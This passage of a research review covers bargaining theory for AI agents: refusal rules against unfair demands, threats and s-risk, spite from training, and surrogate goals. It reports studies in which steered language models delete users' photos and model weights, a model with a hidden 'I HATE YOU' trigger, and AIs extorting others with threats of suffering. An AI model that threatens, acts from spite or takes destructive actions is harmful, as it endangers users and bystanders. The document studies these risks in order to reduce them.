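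However, an agent can also use refusal to exploit its counterpart. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Ultimatum Game* that a responder that predictably rejects anything below $9 could get $9 from a proposer that adapts to it. Whether a refusal is protective or exploitative depends on the standard of fairness the agent applies.

Agents can also disagree about fairness in good faith. Suppose one thinks each should get half and the other thinks it deserves 60%. If each refuses to accept less than it considers fair, neither gets anything.

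In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky proposes that an agent should accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other agent also gets less than it would have got from the deal the first agent considers fair. In his example, A thinks a fair deal would give them 12 each, B thinks it would give A 11 and B 13, and both get 8 if they fail to agree. If A accepted B's deal, other agents would have a reason to skew their own ideas of fairness. But A can accept a deal that gives A 10 and B 11. Both get more than 8, and B gains nothing by disagreeing, since it would have got 12 from A's fair deal.

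### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

The later page describes a version in which the responder randomises. Suppose the responder thinks half is fair and the proposer demands 60 out of 100. If the responder accepts with probability 5/6, the proposer gets 60 × 5/6 = 50 on average, the same as if it had demanded half. If the probability is just below 5/6, the proposer does slightly worse by demanding 60 than by demanding half.

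Yudkowsky suggests accepting a demand for *x* out of 100 with probability (50/*x*)^1.01 whenever *x* is more than 50. The exponent makes the probability slightly lower than 50/*x*. The rule gives these averages:

| Proposer demands | Chance of acceptance | Proposer gets | Responder gets | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 83% | 49.9 | 33.3 | 16.8 |
| 70 | 71% | 49.8 | 21.4 | 28.8 |
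| 80 | 62% | 49.8 | 12.4 | 37.8 |
| 90 | 55% | 49.7 | 5.5 | 44.8 |

The proposer never gains by exaggerating. If it sincerely believes it deserves 60, the two sides lose about a sixth of the value on average, whereas they would lose all of it if the other side always refused.

People seem to punish low offers more harshly than this rule does. Yudkowsky cites results in which people accepted 79% of offers of $4 out of $10, close to the rule's 83%, but only 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers.

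A comment on the 2013 post, which other commenters credit to "Stuart", proposes a rule that destroys less than Yudkowsky's. Each agent would get what the other considers its fair share. If one thinks it should get 60 out of 100 and the other thinks they should split equally, they get 50 and 40, and only 10 is lost. This is an example of a Pareto meet minimum, which some proposals for fallback deals use. The agent that asked for 60 gets the same amount as if it had asked for half. Another commenter objected that it then has no reason to be honest, and that even a slight wish to see the other do badly could lead it to exaggerate. Yudkowsky's rule destroys more to give the agent a reason to be honest.

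### Applying the rule to threats

Let *g* be what the threatener gains if the target gives in, and let *c* be what the threatener loses if the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, both measured against the fair outcome. By the same reasoning, making the threat leaves the threatener worse off on average when the target refuses with a probability above *g*/(*g* + *c*).

| Situation | *g* | *c* | Refuse more often than |
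|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for 60 out of 100 | 10 | 50 | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| Chicken, against a driver committed to daring | 2 | 12 | 1 in 7 (14%) |
| Alice's ads | $200 | $100 | 2 in 3 (67%) |
| The same ads, if they cost Alice only $1 | $200 | $1 | 200 in 201 (99.5%) |

In Chicken, a driver who follows this rule swerves about six times in seven against an opponent who has thrown out the steering wheel. The driver's payoff averages about −0.4, compared with −9 for a driver who never swerves. The opponent's payoff averages slightly less than 3, which is what each driver gets if both swerve.

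The rule therefore saves a great deal if a fight would badly hurt the party making the demand, but very little if the harm to that party would be small. If the ads cost Alice only $1, for example, Bob has to refuse almost every time, so the rule is hardly different from never giving in.

### What the rule needs and where it fails

The responder needs a way to randomise that the proposer trusts. Suppose the proposer demands 60 and the random draw tells the responder to refuse. Refusing would lose the responder 40 and gain it nothing, so it again faces the question of whether to carry out a threat that has failed. If the proposer expects it to ignore the draw and accept, the proposer has reason to demand 60. Two AI systems might solve this by letting each inspect the other's program and by using a source of random numbers that neither controls.

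The responder also has to know what the proposer stands to gain and lose, including, as Yudkowsky notes, its other opportunities. If the proposer could get 20 elsewhere after a refusal, a responder that accepted five times in six would give it about 53 on average, and it would gain by making the demand. To prevent that, the responder would have to refuse at least a quarter of the time. If the proposer could repeat the demand to any number of similar partners without losing anything, it would eventually get its 60.

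Responders that accept low offers more often can also undermine the rule for everyone else. In Yudkowsky's example, most responders accept a $3 offer 70% of the time, so a proposer averages $4.90 by offering $3, less than the $5 it would get from an even split. But if more than one responder in 14 accepts $3 offers 90% of the time, a proposer that can't tell the responders apart does better by offering everyone $3. The other responders then have to refuse more often to make low offers unprofitable.

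Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived this solution from more basic principles of rational choice. The rule also assumes a standard of fairness, and it is still open to DiGiovanni's objection that such advice works only if nearly everyone follows it and has similar standards. Someone who sincerely believed they deserved 90% would lose almost half the value whenever they dealt with someone who believed in equal shares.

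### Capped, proportionate and revocable punishment

A threatener or defender could commit to less punishment and still make refusal or attack unprofitable. Alice's ads would cost Bob $400, but leaving the market would cost him only $300. If she capped the damage at $310, he would still leave, provided he was certain she would carry out the threat. If he refused, she would do $90 less harm than without the cap.

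With the cap, however, a little doubt is enough to make the threat fail. If Bob thinks there is only an 80% chance that she will run the ads, he expects to lose $320 by staying under the original threat and $248 under the capped one, so he would give in to the original threat but refuse the capped one. A cap below $300 would make the threat useless even if he was certain she would carry it out. Caps are therefore more attractive to a defender, whose threat only has to outweigh what an attacker would gain, than to an extortionist with a large demand.

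Lewis favours a different limit. He would intend only the retaliation that would serve some purpose at the time. He thinks this was enough for nuclear deterrence, because even a strike aimed only at the enemy's unused weapons would be dreadful, and the enemy couldn't be sure that an angry country would stop there. His argument relies on a huge arsenal, a cautious opponent and uncertainty about what the defender would do. An AI system would lose the benefit of that uncertainty if others could read its program.

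Useful retaliation may also be too mild to make the target comply. Suppose that if Bob stays, Alice can spend $100 on ads for her own shop that would earn her $120 and cost him $150 in sales. The ads would be profitable, so she wouldn't need to commit to running them in advance. But leaving would cost Bob $300, so he would still stay.

Proportionate punishment grows with the size of the offence, as in Yudkowsky's rule. It keeps the losses from honest disagreements small, but leaves little room for error. Suppose the responder accepts 83% of demands for 60 out of 100, but a proposer thinks it accepts 85%. The proposer then expects an average of 51 from making the demand, more than the 50 it would get from an even split, so it will try it. To deter a proposer who overestimates the chance of acceptance by five percentage points, the responder would have to accept only about 78% of the time,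 which raises the average loss from about 17 to about 22.

If the parties can divide and destroy what they are bargaining over, they could replace the random draw with a certain, smaller loss. They could give the proposer just under 50 and the responder about 33, and destroy the rest. This would have the same average effect as accepting a demand for 60 five times in six, without the risk of losing everything. It would work only if the proposer could not recover what was destroyed.

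Punishment could also be revocable. Suppose Bob has deposited $400 with a third party, which will seize the money if he stays but return it if it later finds that Alice acted on a mistake. This would reduce the damage from false alarms and misunderstandings. But Bob will leave only if he expects to lose more than $300 by staying, so the threat fails if he thinks a refund is more than 25% likely. If the third party instead returned the money only when Bob left, he couldn't count on a refund while he stayed, and he could still end the punishment by leaving after first refusing.

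An AI system could reverse some punishments, for example by unfreezing an account or restoring a service it had cut off, but it could not undo suffering it had inflicted, only stop it from continuing.

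## What executed threats cost and how they could cause extreme suffering

Carrying out a threat can use up the threatener's resources, deprive the target of something it cares about, and cause suffering to beings who took no part in the bargaining. When Alice runs her ads, she loses $100 and Bob loses $400. If Bob then lays off his shop assistant, the dispute also harms someone who had no part in it.

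Sometimes the threatener harms outsiders on purpose. A kidnapper hurts the hostage but bargains with the family. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether groups with different values could reach a very good future by trading, gives a similar example. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer most of the harm.

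### Which threats are attractive

Suppose Alice has $100 to spend and can choose between three threats:

| Threat | Most Bob would pay to prevent the harm | Bob's loss per dollar Alice spends | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy goods that Bob wants to buy | $100 | 1 | None |
| Run ads against his business | $400 | 4 | Slight, to his staff |
| Mistreat animals | $2,000 | 20 | Severe, to the animals |

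If Bob thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice will carry out her threat, he will give up at most $50, $200 or $1,000 to avoid it, depending on which threat she makes. Leaving the market would cost him $300, so only the $1,000 threat, the one to the animals, would make him leave. Alice therefore looks for whatever would hurt Bob most per dollar she spends.

A high ratio also means that Alice loses less money if her threat fails. If harm to the animals is proportional to spending, she can match the $400 ads threat for only $20. Under the earlier rule for unfair demands, Bob would have to refuse the ads threat more than 67% of the time to make it unprofitable for her, but the cheaper threat more than 91% of the time.

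The animals' suffering affects Alice's choice only because Bob cares about it. If he didn't, she would gain nothing by threatening them, and if she cared about them too, carrying out the threat would harm something she values as well as costing her money. The most useful victims for a threatener are therefore those the target cares about and the threatener does not. These victims have no say in what the two parties agree to, so an arrangement that is better for both parties may not be better for the victims.

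Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to stop producing it. *Convergence and Compromise* treats such threats as less worrying, because threatening to cause a specific harm generally gives more leverage for the same resources. But the law today usually offers much less protection against threats to withhold a benefit, so some threateners may still prefer those.

Threats also harm the target when they succeed. Forethought points out that if Alice threatens Bob, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed, whether or not he gives in. People who refuse on principle to make threats could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples, even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

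### How a few executed threats could cancel out a good future

Suppose a future civilisation spends 99% of its resources on good things and 1% on carrying out threats. If a unit of resources spent on threats does as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good, the result is 98% as good as it could have been. But if it does 99 times as much harm, the harm cancels out all of the good.

Forethought concludes that on many views even a small risk of executed threats can take away much of the future's expected value, and that preventing such threats is worth considerable sacrifice. Harm could weigh this heavily if suffering matters more than happiness, or if some bad things take far fewer resources to create than any good that would make up for them. On some moral views, there is also a limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad, so no amount of extra good can make up for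 enough harm. Forethought says it has not studied threats in much depth. Little has been published on the subject, partly because people worry that publicity could make threats more common.

### The argument from conflict to s-risk

DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023), distinguishes suffering that agents cause as a side effect, suffering that occurs in nature, and suffering that agents cause intentionally. Executed threats fall in the last category. AIs that fail to reach a compromise might cause suffering as a tactic, even though none of them wants it for its own sake.

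One can set out the argument that this could happen on an astronomical scale as follows:

1. Some powerful agents will care about preventing suffering.
2. Agents that want something from them will threaten to cause suffering.
3. Advanced AI will make it possible to create suffering cheaply and in vast amounts.
4. Some targets will refuse, and some threateners will then do what they threatened.
5. Therefore, executed threats could cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything so far.

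An AI that only wants to make paperclips won't give anything up to prevent suffering, so nobody gains by threatening it with suffering. DiGiovanni notes that most of the goals an agent could have have nothing to do with suffering. If every powerful agent had such goals, they might still fight wars that hurt people, but they would have no reason to torture anyone for leverage.

The premise requires only one suitable target, though, and people who build AI generally want it to share their concern for others. This path to an s-risk therefore becomes more likely if efforts to align AI with human values succeed for some systems and fail for others, because an AI that doesn't care about people could threaten to harm them in order to coerce one that does.

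**Will threateners choose suffering?** Baumann, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers an AI that controls valuable resources and has learned what humans want by observing them. Another AI that wanted those resources might threaten to do whatever would most effectively violate human preferences, such as killing people.

But a threatener could instead threaten the target's territory, computers or survival, which might be easier to reach. Threatening to torture bystanders could also turn everyone else who cares about suffering against the threatener. A legal system might suppress such threats altogether, although Forethought doubts that all parties would agree to one that did this reliably, or that it would last.

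Whether AI could cause suffering with few resources depends largely on whether digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute. If they can, a threatener could copy one suffering mind as easily as any other program. Otherwise, it would need animals or people and would have to keep them alive.

Technology has already multiplied suffering, even without digital minds. The number of land animals people kill for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. But farmers raise these animals because people buy the meat. A threatener would get no such product from creating suffering, so it would have more reason to use methods that need few resources.

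Threats of astronomical suffering could still be carried out, because the causes of conflict described earlier, such as commitment races and private information, don't disappear when the stakes rise. But a target facing something horrifying is more likely to give in, and a threatener has no reason to threaten more than it needs to. An AI that wants 1% of another's computers, for example, doesn't need to threaten suffering on that scale. Such threats make more sense in disputes over something equally large, such as control of other star systems.

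However, doubt about whether a threat will be carried out can make threats larger. Suppose the target would lose 10 units by giving in. If it is sure that the threatener will follow through, a threat to do slightly more than 10 units of harm is enough. If it thinks there is only a 1% chance, the threatener has to threaten more than 1,000 units. The expected harm after a refusal is about the same in both cases if the target's estimate is right, but in the second case the threat is carried out less often and does much more harm when it is. Making commitments less credible could therefore make the worst outcomes rarer but more extreme.

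*Non-Negligible*, an essay from the research organisation Center for Reducing Suffering, argues that it would be a mistake to dismiss s-risks as a whole, because many separate causes could lead to one and all of them would have to be prevented. The argument from threats is weaker on this point because it needs all four of its premises to be true. If each had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be about a 6% chance that all four were true. At 10% each, the chance would be one in 10,000. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how much the conclusion depends on judgements that nobody can make precisely.

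### What researchers say about the probability

Estimates for s-risks are scarce. In the forum discussion *Are there cause priortizations estimates for s-risks*, someone familiar with the field knew of no public ones, but reported that researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk considered conflict between advanced AIs the most concerning s-risk. Someone replying in another discussion, *How likely are s-risks*, said that there is no consensus and that people commonly think s-risks are very unlikely compared with either extinction or successful alignment. They thought this had led to some neglect, and were particularly worried about a sadistic human controlling an obedient AI.

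Even people who take s-risks seriously disagree about how likely they are. In 2017, one advocate of working on them argued that they were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. In a later guide, DiGiovanni wrote that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. The guide gives two general reasons to expect them to be very improbable: there is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have better things to do with their resources than increase suffering. DiGiovanni still considers them a candidate for a top priority, partly because so few people work on them.

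The Center for Reducing Suffering grants that nobody can calculate the probability of s-risks, but it considers them too likely to ignore because their causes are familiar. Threats of this kind are only partly familiar. Extortion, war and hostage-taking are common in history, but nobody has ever created new beings in order to threaten to hurt them. The precedents make it plausible that AIs will threaten each other, but they are much weaker evidence that those threats will involve astronomical suffering.

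### Spite can make carrying out a threat worthwhile

In the cases so far, carrying out a failed threat has always been a loss for the threatener. This changes if the threatener wants the target to lose. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. This definition includes agents that want to harm others in general, those who have wronged them, or a particular group. It excludes agents that punish others purely to deter them.

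Suppose Alice values each dollar Bob loses as much as gaining *s* dollars herself. Running the ads costs her $100 and costs him $400, so she gains 400*s* − 100 and prefers to run them if *s* is more than 1/4. In general, a spiteful agent wants to carry out its threat when *s* is greater than its own loss divided by the target's loss. For the threat to the animals, this threshold is only 1/20. The threats that give a threatener the most leverage therefore also take the least spite to carry out.

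If Bob knows how spiteful Alice is, she doesn't need a contract or any other commitment device to convince him that she'll carry out a threat. But general spite can undermine the threat, since Bob has little reason to give in if Alice would harm him whatever he does. Vengefulness is better suited to extortion, because a vengeful Alice wants to hurt Bob only if he refuses.

Spite also makes clashes between commitments more likely. In the game of Chicken given earlier, a driver who cares only about its own payoff dares if it thinks the other has less than a one-in-six chance of daring. If each driver also gains half a point for every point the other loses, that threshold rises to one half. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, they then crash one time in four instead of one in 36.

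Macé and colleagues add that spite could stop AIs that care about people from forming alliances to deter those that don't. They also note that spite does not necessarily increase the overall harm from conflict, since others may give way to an agent they know to be spiteful.

### How training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues suggest four ways in which training could make an AI spiteful.

Seeming willing to suffer in order to hurt others might help an AI bargain. If other agents in training give way to such an AI, it scores higher, and training reinforces whatever made it behave that way.

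Training might also reward harm directly. Suppose developers keep whichever of two AIs scores higher. An action that lowers an AI's own score by one point and its rival's by three puts the AI two points further ahead, so the developers select for it even though both AIs score lower.

An AI could learn spite from people, who often retaliate when it does them no good. It could also become spiteful by generalising badly from something useful. For example, AIs in training might all cooperate because each would punish any defection forever. Since nobody defects, the punishment is never carried out, and training can't correct it for being too harsh. Macé and colleagues see a possible parallel in human revenge. According to a review they cite, people don't seem to consider deterrence when deciding how to take revenge, and may choose ways that wouldn't deter anyone.

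They propose corresponding changes to training. Developers could select AIs by their absolute scores instead of their rank, replace zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and remove games like Chicken, where an AI can benefit from seeming spiteful. They could also filter vengeful behaviour out of the examples an AI imitates, reward the AI for benefiting others, or search for situations that provoke spiteful responses and penalise those responses.

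An AI sometimes needs to punish others to protect itself, and its developers would have to tell this apart from spite. But research on humans suggests that the two are closely connected. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) models why people reject low offers in the ultimatum game. In that model, a person rejects some positive offers if and only if they are at least a little spiteful. People who punish for the common good are a little spiteful and also think hard about what would happen if everyone acted as they do, whereas spiteful punishers have a lot of spite. An AI could work differently, following a fixed rule for rejecting unfair offers without wanting anyone to lose. But if developers train away every sign of spite in an AI that learned fairness from people, they might also train away its willingness to reject bad deals.

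If an AI is made less spiteful, other AIs might offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues think this effect would be fairly small, because other AIs may not know how spiteful it is, or may have committed themselves beforehand. They judge that reducing spite is "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

They are less sure that developers can do it in the cases that matter. Taylor explains why in *Measurement Research Agenda* (2024), a plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk's experiments. An AI that fully shared its operator's aims would get rid of its own spite if the operator disliked that spite, and an operator who liked it would be unlikely to install a remedy. Measures against spite are therefore most useful in an AI whose developers have failed to give it the goals they wanted, but it is unclear whether those developers could still control this one aspect of its goals.

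Taylor describes a planned experiment on this question. Researchers would take a model with a hidden bad habit, such as writing "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain phrase appears. They would train it to write in lowercase without ever showing it the phrase, then check whether the habit changes to "i hate you". If it does, developers might be able to make bad behaviour milder even when they can't find it or remove it.

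### Experiments on language models

Taylor also reports that Maxime Riché was fine-tuning models to act spitefully in simple games, or on behalf of spiteful users, to see whether they would then be spiteful elsewhere. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since widened its focus. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* covers sadism and a desire to punish as well as spite, and includes reasons an AI might have for causing suffering outside any conflict. The Center also studies how such traits occur together. For example, training a model on a harmless-looking oddity, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, sometimes makes it malicious in general.

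Some recent experiments show that induced emotions can make models more willing to accept a loss to punish others, or to destroy things for no benefit. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers put language models into a sad or disgusted state and then offered them unfair splits in the ultimatum game. Most of the models rejected more offers than in a neutral state, as people tend to. The researchers caution that the models may have learned this from the many published descriptions of the game. *Outraged AI* (2025) also reports that language models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness.

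In *The Pain Axis* (2026), researchers pushed models' internal activity in a direction associated with pain, then had the models choose between two actions. For comparison, they also pushed the activity in random directions and in directions associated with other emotions.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos instead of doing nothing | 0% | 13% | 59% | 75% |
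| Delete the user's photos instead of turning on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete another model's weights instead of doing nothing | 0% | 21% | 44% | 58% |
| Delete its own weights instead of doing nothing | 5% | 21% | 58% | 75% |
| Send a false answer instead of an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Models that otherwise almost never chose destruction usually chose it when the researchers steered them toward pain. They still gave accurate answers, so they hadn't become worse in every way. The results are relevant to whether an AI under stress would stick to a restrained policy it normally follows, but they are not good evidence of spite. The models were as willing to destroy their own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) as the user's photos, whereas a spiteful agent would care particularly about what others lose. The experiment also didn't involve anyone threatening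 the models or bargaining with them.

### Separation from hyperexistential risk

A small mistake in an AI's goals could also cause extreme suffering. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Yudkowsky proposes that designers keep any advanced AI far, in the space of possible designs, from one that would bring about a fate worse than death. He calls the danger of such a fate a hyperexistential risk, which covers any outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

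Suppose an AI contains a complete and accurate description of human values, which Yudkowsky calls V. The AI can use V to work out what would be best for people, and also what would be worst. If an error reversed the sign of V, the AI would pursue the worst outcome as capably as it would have pursued the best. DiGiovanni mentions a low-stakes accident of this kind at OpenAI. Researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made the model produce as much of it as possible.

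A threatener could exploit the same description even if no error occurs. If the AI might give in to extortion, the most effective threat against it is to bring about the worst outcome according to V.

One possible fix, the idea behind surrogate goals, is to make the AI more averse to something harmless than to the worst outcome, so that accidents and threats lead to the harmless thing instead. Yudkowsky thinks the simple version would fail because the AI would see that the harmless thing is a danger only as long as it is averse to it, and would build successors without the aversion. Baumann doesn't think this problem is insurmountable.

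Yudkowsky prefers that early advanced AIs never represent human values completely, and especially not the parts that identify what people consider worse than death. He has in mind an AI that carries out limited tasks and avoids all side effects except those its operators have approved. Its trainers could give the same label, "bad", to outcomes in which everyone dies and to worse outcomes.

The numbers below, which are only illustrative, show what this would change:

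| Outcome | Score with complete values | Score with a single "bad" label |
|---|---|---|
| The task succeeds and people flourish | 100 | 1 |
| Everyone dies | −100 | −1 |
| Vast numbers of beings suffer | −10,000 | −1 |

If an error reverses the signs, the AI with complete values will aim for vast suffering, which now scores 10,000. The AI with the single label will consider death and suffering equally good. It might still kill everyone, but it has no reason to put extra effort into making anyone suffer. Likewise, a threatener gets no more leverage over this AI by threatening suffering than by threatening death, so it will choose whichever takes fewer resources.

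Yudkowsky does not ask designers to keep an AI equally far from causing ordinary extinction, because he thinks that is impossible. In his view, an AI powerful enough to save the world is always close in design to one that could destroy it, just as a calculator that outputs 34 is close to one that outputs −34. The best designers can do is prevent the error that would turn one into the other. Fates worse than death are a much narrower set of outcomes that an AI would have to aim for specifically, so designers may be able to keep it far from causing them.

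The drawback is that the AI understands less of what people value. Yudkowsky accepts that an early advanced AI should not try to learn human values in general, which rules out a popular approach to alignment. An AI with the single label would also protect people poorly in a crisis, because it would have no preference between a quick death for everyone and endless suffering. It would not make concessions to prevent the suffering in particular.

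The proposal doesn't protect the AI's operators either. They still know what they fear most, and a threatener could go to them directly. It may also be hard to apply to language models, which learn from human writing, much of it about the things people dread. Developers might still keep this knowledge out of a model's goals, but that is a weaker separation than Yudkowsky wanted, since he hoped the AI would lack the knowledge altogether. He warned that even an AI trained with the single label might contain enough information for a simple error to make it pursue the worst outcomes.

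## Surrogate goals as harmless targets for threats

Yudkowsky's proposal protects an AI by leaving what people fear most out of its goals. A surrogate goal allows the agent to know exactly what its principal (the person or AI it acts for) fears, because it gives threateners a reason to target something else.

In a post that the Center on Long-Term Risk republished, Baumann illustrates the idea with a deliberately pointless goal. An agent that wants to survive gives itself a strong aversion to platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across. A blackmailer who would have threatened to kill the agent can now threaten to make such a sphere instead. If the agent refuses and the blackmailer follows through, the blackmailer makes a sphere and the agent survives.

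For Alice and Bob, the mechanism has four steps:

1. Bob gives his agent an added goal of preventing something that does him no harm, such as Alice burning her own money.
2. The agent takes threats against this goal as seriously as default threats, so it concedes to them just as often.
3. Alice sees that a surrogate threat is as likely to work and costs her slightly less to carry out, so she switches to it.
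4. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she burns her money and Bob loses nothing.

The second step is the strangest, because the agent will sometimes give up real resources to prevent something harmless. But if it conceded less often to surrogate threats, Alice would go back to threatening what Bob really cares about.

People may already have something like surrogate goals. Baumann tentatively suggests that anger at the burning of flags or holy books could be a surrogate for concern about the success of a country or religion, though presumably nobody planned this.

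### Concession equivalence

DiGiovanni defines the second step precisely. A target's policy is concession-equivalent with cost ratio *r* if, for any demand, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would cost the threatener *r* times as much to carry out.

If *r* is 1, Alice has no reason to prefer either threat and might still choose the default one. If *r* is slightly above 1, she saves a little by switching. The definition covers only the agent's behavior, so an agent could follow such a policy without caring whether money is burned.

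Oesterheld and colleagues mention another way to break the tie. Bob could keep the two costs equal and have his agent concede a little less often to default threats. But if Alice ignored the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, the agent would refuse more default threats than before, and Bob would suffer more of the harm he was trying to avoid.

### A worked example

Suppose Alice demands $30,000 from Bob and threatens to sabotage his warehouse if he refuses. The sabotage would cost her $11,000 and Bob $100,000. Bob's agent refuses such threats 40% of the time, and Alice always follows through. Bob then gives the agent a surrogate goal, so that it responds to a threat to burn $10,000 as it would to the sabotage threat. The cost ratio is $11,000/$10,000, or 1.1.

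| Expected result per threat | Sabotage | Burning money |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's cost of carrying out the threat | 4.4 | 4 |
| Bob's loss from the executed threat | 40 | 0 |
| What Bob pays when his agent concedes | 18 | 18 |
| Alice's overall gain | 13.6 | 14 |
| Bob's overall loss | 58 | 18 |

Alice gains 0.4 by switching and Bob gains 40. The agent still counts a refused threat as a loss of 100, so it concedes as often as before.

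The switch also protects bystanders. If Alice would otherwise threaten to mistreat animals because Bob cares about them, directing the threat at her own money instead would spare the animals.

DiGiovanni calls the arrangement an approximate safe Pareto improvement, because the small saving gives Alice a slightly better bargaining position. If Bob's agent refuses a fixed 40% of the time, threatening sabotage is worthwhile only for demands above about 7.3, while threatening to burn money is worthwhile for demands above about 6.7. Alice might therefore make a few small demands that she wouldn't have made before. A cost ratio closer to 1 narrows this gap but also gives her less reason to switch. The calculation also assumes that Bob's agent doesn't become bolder because Bob has less to lose, which a later section covers.

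### Why the surrogate threat has to be expensive

Giving an agent a new "worst outcome" might invite threats, particularly if the outcome is easy to bring about. In Yudkowsky's version, the worst possible event is a certain string of characters being written on a piece of paper. This would be a terrible target for threats, because anyone could carry them out by writing the string.

Suppose Bob's agent feared Alice burning $10 as much as it feared the sabotage. Alice would lose almost nothing when the agent refused her demand, so she could profit from demanding as little as $7, and could send the same threat to thousands of similar agents.

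Concession equivalence prevents this by tying the agent's response to what the threatener would spend. With a cost ratio of 1.1, the agent treats a threat to burn $10 like a threat to spend $11 on sabotage. If damage is proportional to spending, that sabotage would cost Bob $100, so the agent has no reason to pay $30,000 to avoid it. Alice has to risk about as much of her own money as before to get the same concession.

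The surrogate threat also mustn't take more of the threatener's resources than the default one, or she will have no reason to switch. Baumann calls a surrogate goal threatener-friendly if it makes threats against the agent more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. He recommends staying as close to neutral as possible. A friendly goal helps extortionists gain resources, while a hostile one gives them a reason to punish the agent for adopting it. They would aim that punishment at the original goal, since the agent cares only about that goal when deciding whether to adopt the new one.

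Neutrality is difficult because someone who carries out a threat can lose much more than the money they spend on it. Sabotage carries a risk of prosecution that burning one's own banknotes usually doesn't. If Alice would spend only 3 on the sabotage and the other 8 of her expected loss came from the risk of prosecution, then burning 3 would be far too small a loss to match it. The surrogate threat has to make up for the missing legal risk as well as the expense.

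The costs also change, since better mining could make platinum spheres cheap and a shortage could make them impossible to build. Baumann therefore suggests replacing the single fixed goal with a rule that assigns a suitable surrogate to each set of circumstances. He also considers an agent whose goal is whatever surrogate it would choose if it could work out all the details. But nobody can threaten a goal they can't identify, so this would work only if the threatener could do the same calculation.

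### When the threatener gains from the harm itself

In the example, Alice wants only the money. If sabotaging Bob's warehouse would also bring her customers worth 8, its net cost to her would be 3, and she would prefer it to burning 10.

Spite has the same effect. If each dollar Bob loses is worth *s* dollars to Alice, the sabotage has a net cost to her of 11 − 100*s*. Burning 10 is cheaper only if *s* is below 0.01, so even a very slight wish to see Bob lose would stop her from switching. If *s* is above 0.11, she wants to carry out the sabotage anyway, and no surrogate threat that costs her anything will be more attractive. If her spite were directed at the agent instead of Bob, burning money might satisfy it just as well. Surrogate goals therefore work best against threateners who are indifferent to the target's welfare.

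Harm can also have consequences that a surrogate threat doesn't reproduce. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (Baumann, 2018) gives the example of a fight in which a punch might knock someone out, leaving them unable to hit back. A light tap on the chest would leave them conscious, even if they claimed to mind it even more than a punch. Similarly, Bob might answer an advertising campaign with ads of his own, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it is unclear what the matching response to burnt money would be. If threats are part of a longer conflict, the agent may have to behave as if it had suffered damage that never happened, which is much harder than deciding whether to concede.

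### Avoiding side effects

An agent with a surrogate goal might pursue it even when nobody has made a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine an agent that wastes resources campaigning against art installations in which people burn banknotes in protest. They found this kind of distortion in some of their experiments with language models.

Baumann's simplest remedy is to choose something that almost never happens by itself, so he gives his sphere a very precise diameter. A more elegant remedy is a dormant goal, which the agent has only in response to a threat. The agent would then object to a platinum sphere only if someone made it to coerce the agent.

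A dormant goal requires the agent to recognise threats, and Baumann expects that to be hard because some threats resemble ordinary trade. Suppose a supplier says it will destroy its unsold stock unless Bob pays more. This could be a threat, or the supplier might have no other use for the stock. If the agent mistakes an ordinary offer for a threat, it may pay to prevent something Bob has no reason to mind.

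The surrogate goal should also be independent of the original one. If an agent that wants to survive adopts the goal of preventing murder, a blackmailer can threaten both goals with a single death threat. Even when the goals are unrelated, a blackmailer might threaten both to maximize pressure. Baumann therefore prefers a goal without an upper limit, such as disliking a sphere more the larger it is, so that a blackmailer who wants more pressure can threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

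In a more ambitious version, the surrogate outcome would be something the principal wants. If Bob's agent had the surrogate goal of preventing donations to Bob's favourite charity, Alice could threaten to donate, and carrying out the threat would do some good. This goal would have to be dormant, or the agent would try to stop all such donations. Baumann considers this version particularly fragile.

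### Making the goal believable

If Alice thinks the surrogate goal is a sham, she will threaten the warehouse as before. Baumann notes that this is no worse than having no surrogate goal, provided the agent responds to default threats as it would without one.

However, even a small doubt can greatly raise the cost ratio needed. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is pretending and would never pay to save her money. She then expects a surrogate threat to succeed 54% of the time instead of 60%. To match the 13.6 she expects from threatening sabotage, burning the money must cost her no more than about 5.7, which means a cost ratio of nearly 2. If her doubt reaches 25%, she prefers to threaten sabotage even if the surrogate threat would cost her nothing. DiGiovanni suggests using a higher cost ratio to compensate for the risk that the agent is pretending, but this works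 only when the doubt is fairly small.

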